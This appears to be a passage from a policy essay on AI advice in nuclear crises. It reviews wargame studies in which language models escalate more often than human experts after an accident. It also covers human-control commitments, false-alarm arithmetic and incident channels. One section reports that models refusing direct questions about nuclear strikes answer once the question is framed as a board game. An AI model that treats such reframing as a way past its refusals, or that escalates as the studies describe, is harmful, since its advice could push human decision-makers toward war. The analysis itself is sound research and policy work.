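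In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same game, though it had no nuclear options. The 214 human players were experts with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds. They formed 48 teams that advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used it regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then had to plan what to do next.

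GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o only 9. In the first move, all three models preferred to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive than the experts, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often chose to let the AI weapon pick targets. The clearest gap came after the accident. Among teams that had begun with de-escalatory actions, 65 percent of the human teams turned to aggressive ones in the second move, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The human figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the difference from GPT-4 may be chance.

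The simulated teams also rarely argued. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what a team chose. A real group with one stubborn doubter might have behaved differently, as the crew of B-59 did.

This comes closest to comparing how people and models respond after an accident, but the teams knew their own side's weapon had misfired, so it doesn't test whether they would recognise an opponent's accident.

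### What the games can tell a government

A model that plays a leader in a game may not behave the same way as a system advising a real one, which would have different instructions, documents and tools. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. Payne replies in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that no one is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that models already advise human strategists. Those strategists may well use them for wargames, so role-play is one of the real uses. The refusals Touchent found are also a poor safeguard, since presenting the question as a game removes them.

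The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the stronger action gained territory in proportion to how much stronger it was, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down the armed forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which made the first tactical strike more valuable. A model that escalated may therefore only have been playing well. But the rules did not force models to escalate, since GPT-5.2 held back in most games without a deadline, and lost. The setting still matters. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected escalation when they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In their first game, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

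*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that these experiments provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The published literature on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, governments overstate in public how willing they are to use the weapons, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a war between human leaders. The objection is weaker if the results are used to predict what advice a model would give, because that model would have been trained on the same texts.

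Prompts can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the company Mistral. Asking the model to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its choice of words less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, a careless or hostile user could probably raise it just as easily. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims, so they cannot say whether the model made better decisions or only became more passive.

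Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the exact percentages are out of date. Jensen and colleagues also limit their findings to the versions they tested. The problem remains, though, because newer models are not reliably closer to human judgement. GPT-4o, for example, matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did.

### A better test of accidents

The effect of accidents is worth studying, but Payne's game could not measure it. Every game included the accident rule, so there were no otherwise identical games without accidents for comparison. The benchmark has no accidents, and its options do not include asking for more information, which is what Petrov's defenders most want an adviser to do.

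A better test would run each crisis twice, once with a deliberate strike by the opponent and once with the same strike as an accident. The evidence would differ slightly, as it might in reality; after an accident, for example, the opponent's other forces might stay in their bases. The main measures would be how often the model retaliates in each version. Suppose one model retaliates after 10 of 100 accidents and 12 of 100 deliberate attacks. It is restrained, but it can hardly tell the two apart. Another model that retaliates after 20 of the accidents and 90 of the attacks distinguishes them well, but it retaliates after twice as many accidents, a mistake that could start a war.

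The test should also record the probability the player assigns to each strike being an accident. If 30 percent of the strikes are accidents, a well-calibrated player's estimates should average about 30 percent and be higher for the strikes that really are accidents. Since nobody knows the true rate for a nuclear crisis, researchers should repeat the test at several rates and see whether the conclusions change. Some accidents should weaken or delay an action, and play should continue after them.

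A player that has an accident needs a way to explain it, and its opponent needs a way to check the explanation. Researchers could then measure how quickly players admit accidents and how often opponents accept each kind of explanation, true or false.

Human experts should play the same crises, alone and with a model advising them, because the effect of its advice depends on whether people follow it. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a related study that put participants in a position like Petrov's, with an AI system to support their decision. It reports signs of automation bias in both people and language models.

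## What rules on human control require

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). At least five of them have made their own promises, but these cover different steps between sensor and launch.

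| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, where critical to informing the president | Policy of one administration |
| US defence act for 2025 | Only carrying out the president's decision | No | Policy written into law |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes | No | Statement by two leaders |
| UN Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, as part of NC3 | Not binding; no nuclear-weapon state voted for it |
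| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Only as a "major military" action | Unclear | An American official's description |
| Ban-treaty parties, December 2026 | Yes | Yes, including early warning | Appeal by states without nuclear weapons |

### What the texts cover

The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* contains the broadest American promise of human control, which covers every step critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. Britain and France have a similar policy. But each government judges for itself which steps are critical, and a later administration can replace the review.

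The U.S. Congress wrote a narrower policy into law. Under the *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This policy requires a person to act to carry out an order, but not to check the warning that led to it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks.

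A more recent proposal concerns military force in general. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed a week before the House passed its own version on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

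In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point. This joint position was the first such step between the two countries, and it covers only the final decision to use the weapons. India took a similar position at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

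UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further by demanding human control and oversight over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The preamble mentions automation bias and shorter response times, two of the main worries about the human check, but the resolution sets no minimum time for that check and no standard for the information the person receives.

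The nuclear-weapon states all opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its delegation had objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general because it might lead to centralised global control of the technology, so the no vote does not show that Washington wants machines to launch missiles. The Assembly passed the companion resolution by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel and North Korea also against, according to the United Nations.

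The published accounts of the Trump–Xi talks of 19 November 2026 contain less about military AI than Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards. He said both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only a general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. The two presidents also signed up to a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply,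 according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Bessent's version is wider than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional weapons, where inadvertent escalation would probably begin. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and an air-defence battery shooting at one aircraft may not count as a "major" action.

### A person who only sees the alarm

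The argument from the fog of war requires a person who can doubt a warning, wait and ask questions. But a government could keep most of these promises with an officer who has three minutes, one screen and orders to pass on any warning the screen marks as high-confidence.

Such a person adds very little, partly for mathematical reasons. The wartime satellite alarm had a 3.4 percent chance of being real. An officer who knows only that the computer has reported an attack cannot tell a false report from a true one. If the officer rejects half of all alarms, false alarms and real warnings both fall by half, and the ones that get through still have a 3.4 percent chance of being real.

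If other evidence lets the officer accept 95 percent of real warnings but only 5 percent of false ones, acceptance multiplies the odds of an attack by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. The chance that an accepted warning is real rises to about 40 percent. That is still far too low to justify a launch, so the officer's approval should be one check among several.

### What would make the check real

The first requirement is enough time to decide, because the other conditions are useless without it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, and the computer would probably have corrected itself if they had waited. Promising to keep a person in the loop does not give that person more time. The time available depends on where the enemy's submarines are, whether a country's own missiles can survive an attack, and whether its plans call for launching before the first explosion.

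The officer also needs information that has not passed through the software that raised the alarm. Without it, extra time would do little to help the officer check whether the alarm is real. In November 1979, direct reports from the radar sites showed that an attack warning was false. On the *Gettysburg*, by contrast, the new watch did not know that the ship's friend-or-foe system was faulty. A useful rule would therefore require a separate feed from at least one sensor, and an up-to-date list of known faults handed over at every change of shift.

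Authority to refuse is harder to write into a rule. The Soviet pilot who shot down the Korean airliner in 1983 had recognised it as a civilian type of aircraft, and later said he did not tell the ground controllers because they had not asked. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a US missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him.

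The Air Force wanted obedience because an enemy might hope for refusals if each crew judged the president's order for itself. The missile force is also built to work around refusals. According to the former launch officer Bruce Blair, five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch all 50, so three could refuse without stopping the launch. The right to doubt therefore matters more at the assessment step, before there is an order. It should also allow people only to hold fire, as the Iranian shootdown of 2020 showed.

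Finally, officers need practice with alarms that turn out to be false. Crews testing the *Vincennes*'s combat system could guess the direction and timing of the mock attacks, which is poor preparation for deciding whether there is an attack at all. Drills should mix convincing false alarms with realistic attacks in an unpredictable order, because officers who drilled only on false alarms would learn to dismiss every alarm.

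Drills could also measure whether the check works, though slowly. To show with 95 percent confidence that an officer accepts fewer than one convincing false alarm in 20, examiners would need 59 correct rejections in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At one such drill a month, that takes almost five years. Pooling results from many officers would be faster but would measure the group, and one officer might still be much worse than the rest. The drills also need separate equipment, as the alarm of November 1979 showed.

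### Would delay weaken deterrence?

Opponents of delay and supporters of automatic retaliation both argue that a country that waits may be unable to respond, which could tempt an enemy to attack.

How much retaliation has to be certain depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Let *G* be the gain from a strike that goes unanswered, *L* the loss if the victim retaliates, and *q* the chance of retaliation. A calculating attacker would strike only if

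(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*, or equivalently *q* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If an attacker would lose 19 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from the strike, any chance of retaliation above 5 percent is enough to deter it. Careful checking that reduced the chance from 95 to 80 percent would not change this attacker's decision.

The calculation assumes that the attacker could have peace by not attacking. A leader convinced that war is coming anyway might be swayed by a small drop in the chance of retaliation. But the same leader would also be the most likely to misread an alarm, so speed is most dangerous in the same crisis where it is most useful. Submarines that can retaliate days later ease both problems, for countries that can afford them.

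### One person with sole authority

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, even when no attack is under way. Rules on human control do not limit this authority, and the law on "positive human actions" is based on the assumption that people will carry out the order. In *Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*, Drozdenko (2022) called for an end to sole authority.

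Requiring a second person's consent would make the country less likely to launch on a false alarm but more likely to fail to respond to a real attack. Suppose the president would accept 10 percent of false alarms and reject 10 percent of real warnings, and a second official has the same error rates. If both must agree and their errors are independent, they would accept only 1 percent of false alarms but fail to respond to 19 percent of real attacks. In practice they would probably hear the same briefing, so their errors would overlap and the second person would help less. If some of the country's forces survive, a failure to respond is easier to repair than a mistaken launch, because the country can still respond late but cannot undo a launch.

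The best-known American proposal would not stop a president from launching nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm. The bill, which Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced in 2016, would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and authorised it. The bar would not apply once the president had determined that an enemy had already launched a nuclear strike, as a president deceived by a false alarm would have done. The bill is worth supporting because it would restrain a reckless president, but preventing a mistaken launch would require a different safeguard, such as a rule against launching on warning alone.

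### Can anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot tell from outside a command post whether a person or a program approves a warning. An inspector inside could learn only what the software did that day, and engineers could change it the next. Governments also have good reason to keep rivals away from systems that an attacker might disable. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding of November 2026, or which operations count as major.

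This is a strong objection to a treaty that depends on inspecting software, but a weaker one to the promise itself. A country that agrees to have fewer missiles may be worse off if its rival cheats, but a country that checks its warnings properly is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. Publishing the policy, as Resolution 80/23 asks, would give an officer in Petrov's position a rule to point to when refusing to confirm an alarm, though it would not prove compliance.

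Governments can more easily verify measures that slow the forces down. For example, inspectors could confirm that warheads are in storage and not on missiles. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. The main objection is that in a crisis both sides might rush to put the weapons back on alert, and each could mistake the other's hurry for preparation to attack. Keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coast would avoid most of this rush. In Barrett and colleagues' model, it also reduced the risk by more than keeping missiles off alert half the time did. This measure would be harder to verify, because submarines are meant to stay hidden.

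### Notices and incident agreements

Launch notices give warning officers a harmless explanation for an alarm before it sounds. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Norway's notice in 1995 never reached the radar crew, so an agreement should also require each country to confirm that its own operators received the notice.

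Sharing live warning data would go further. Over the New Year of 2000, when officials feared the date change would make computers fail, Russian officers sat with Americans at a base in Colorado and watched American warning data. Later that year the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never opened it. During a war, shared data might not persuade anyone, because each side would suspect the other of faking it. Sharing could help most with accidents and launches by third countries, when both sides would want to know what had happened.

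The usual model for preventing accidents between forces is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with two Soviet destroyers in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and set up a yearly meeting of naval officers to go through complaints. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

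Autonomous vehicles would make some of its rules easier to keep and others harder. A programmer can make a drone boat keep its distance every time. But captains can radio each other to ask about a strange manoeuvre, while a drone may have nobody aboard to answer. An agreement would need to name a person on each side who can answer for its drones and, ideally, recall them. It would also have to deal with deception, since a government could blame a deliberate attack on a software fault. Preserved logs might support an honest explanation, but only if the other side believed nobody had altered them.

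In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Governments may not use a channel promptly even when they have one, as happened with India's stray missile in 2022. The new channel would be more useful if both governments agreed in advance which events they must report and within how many minutes.
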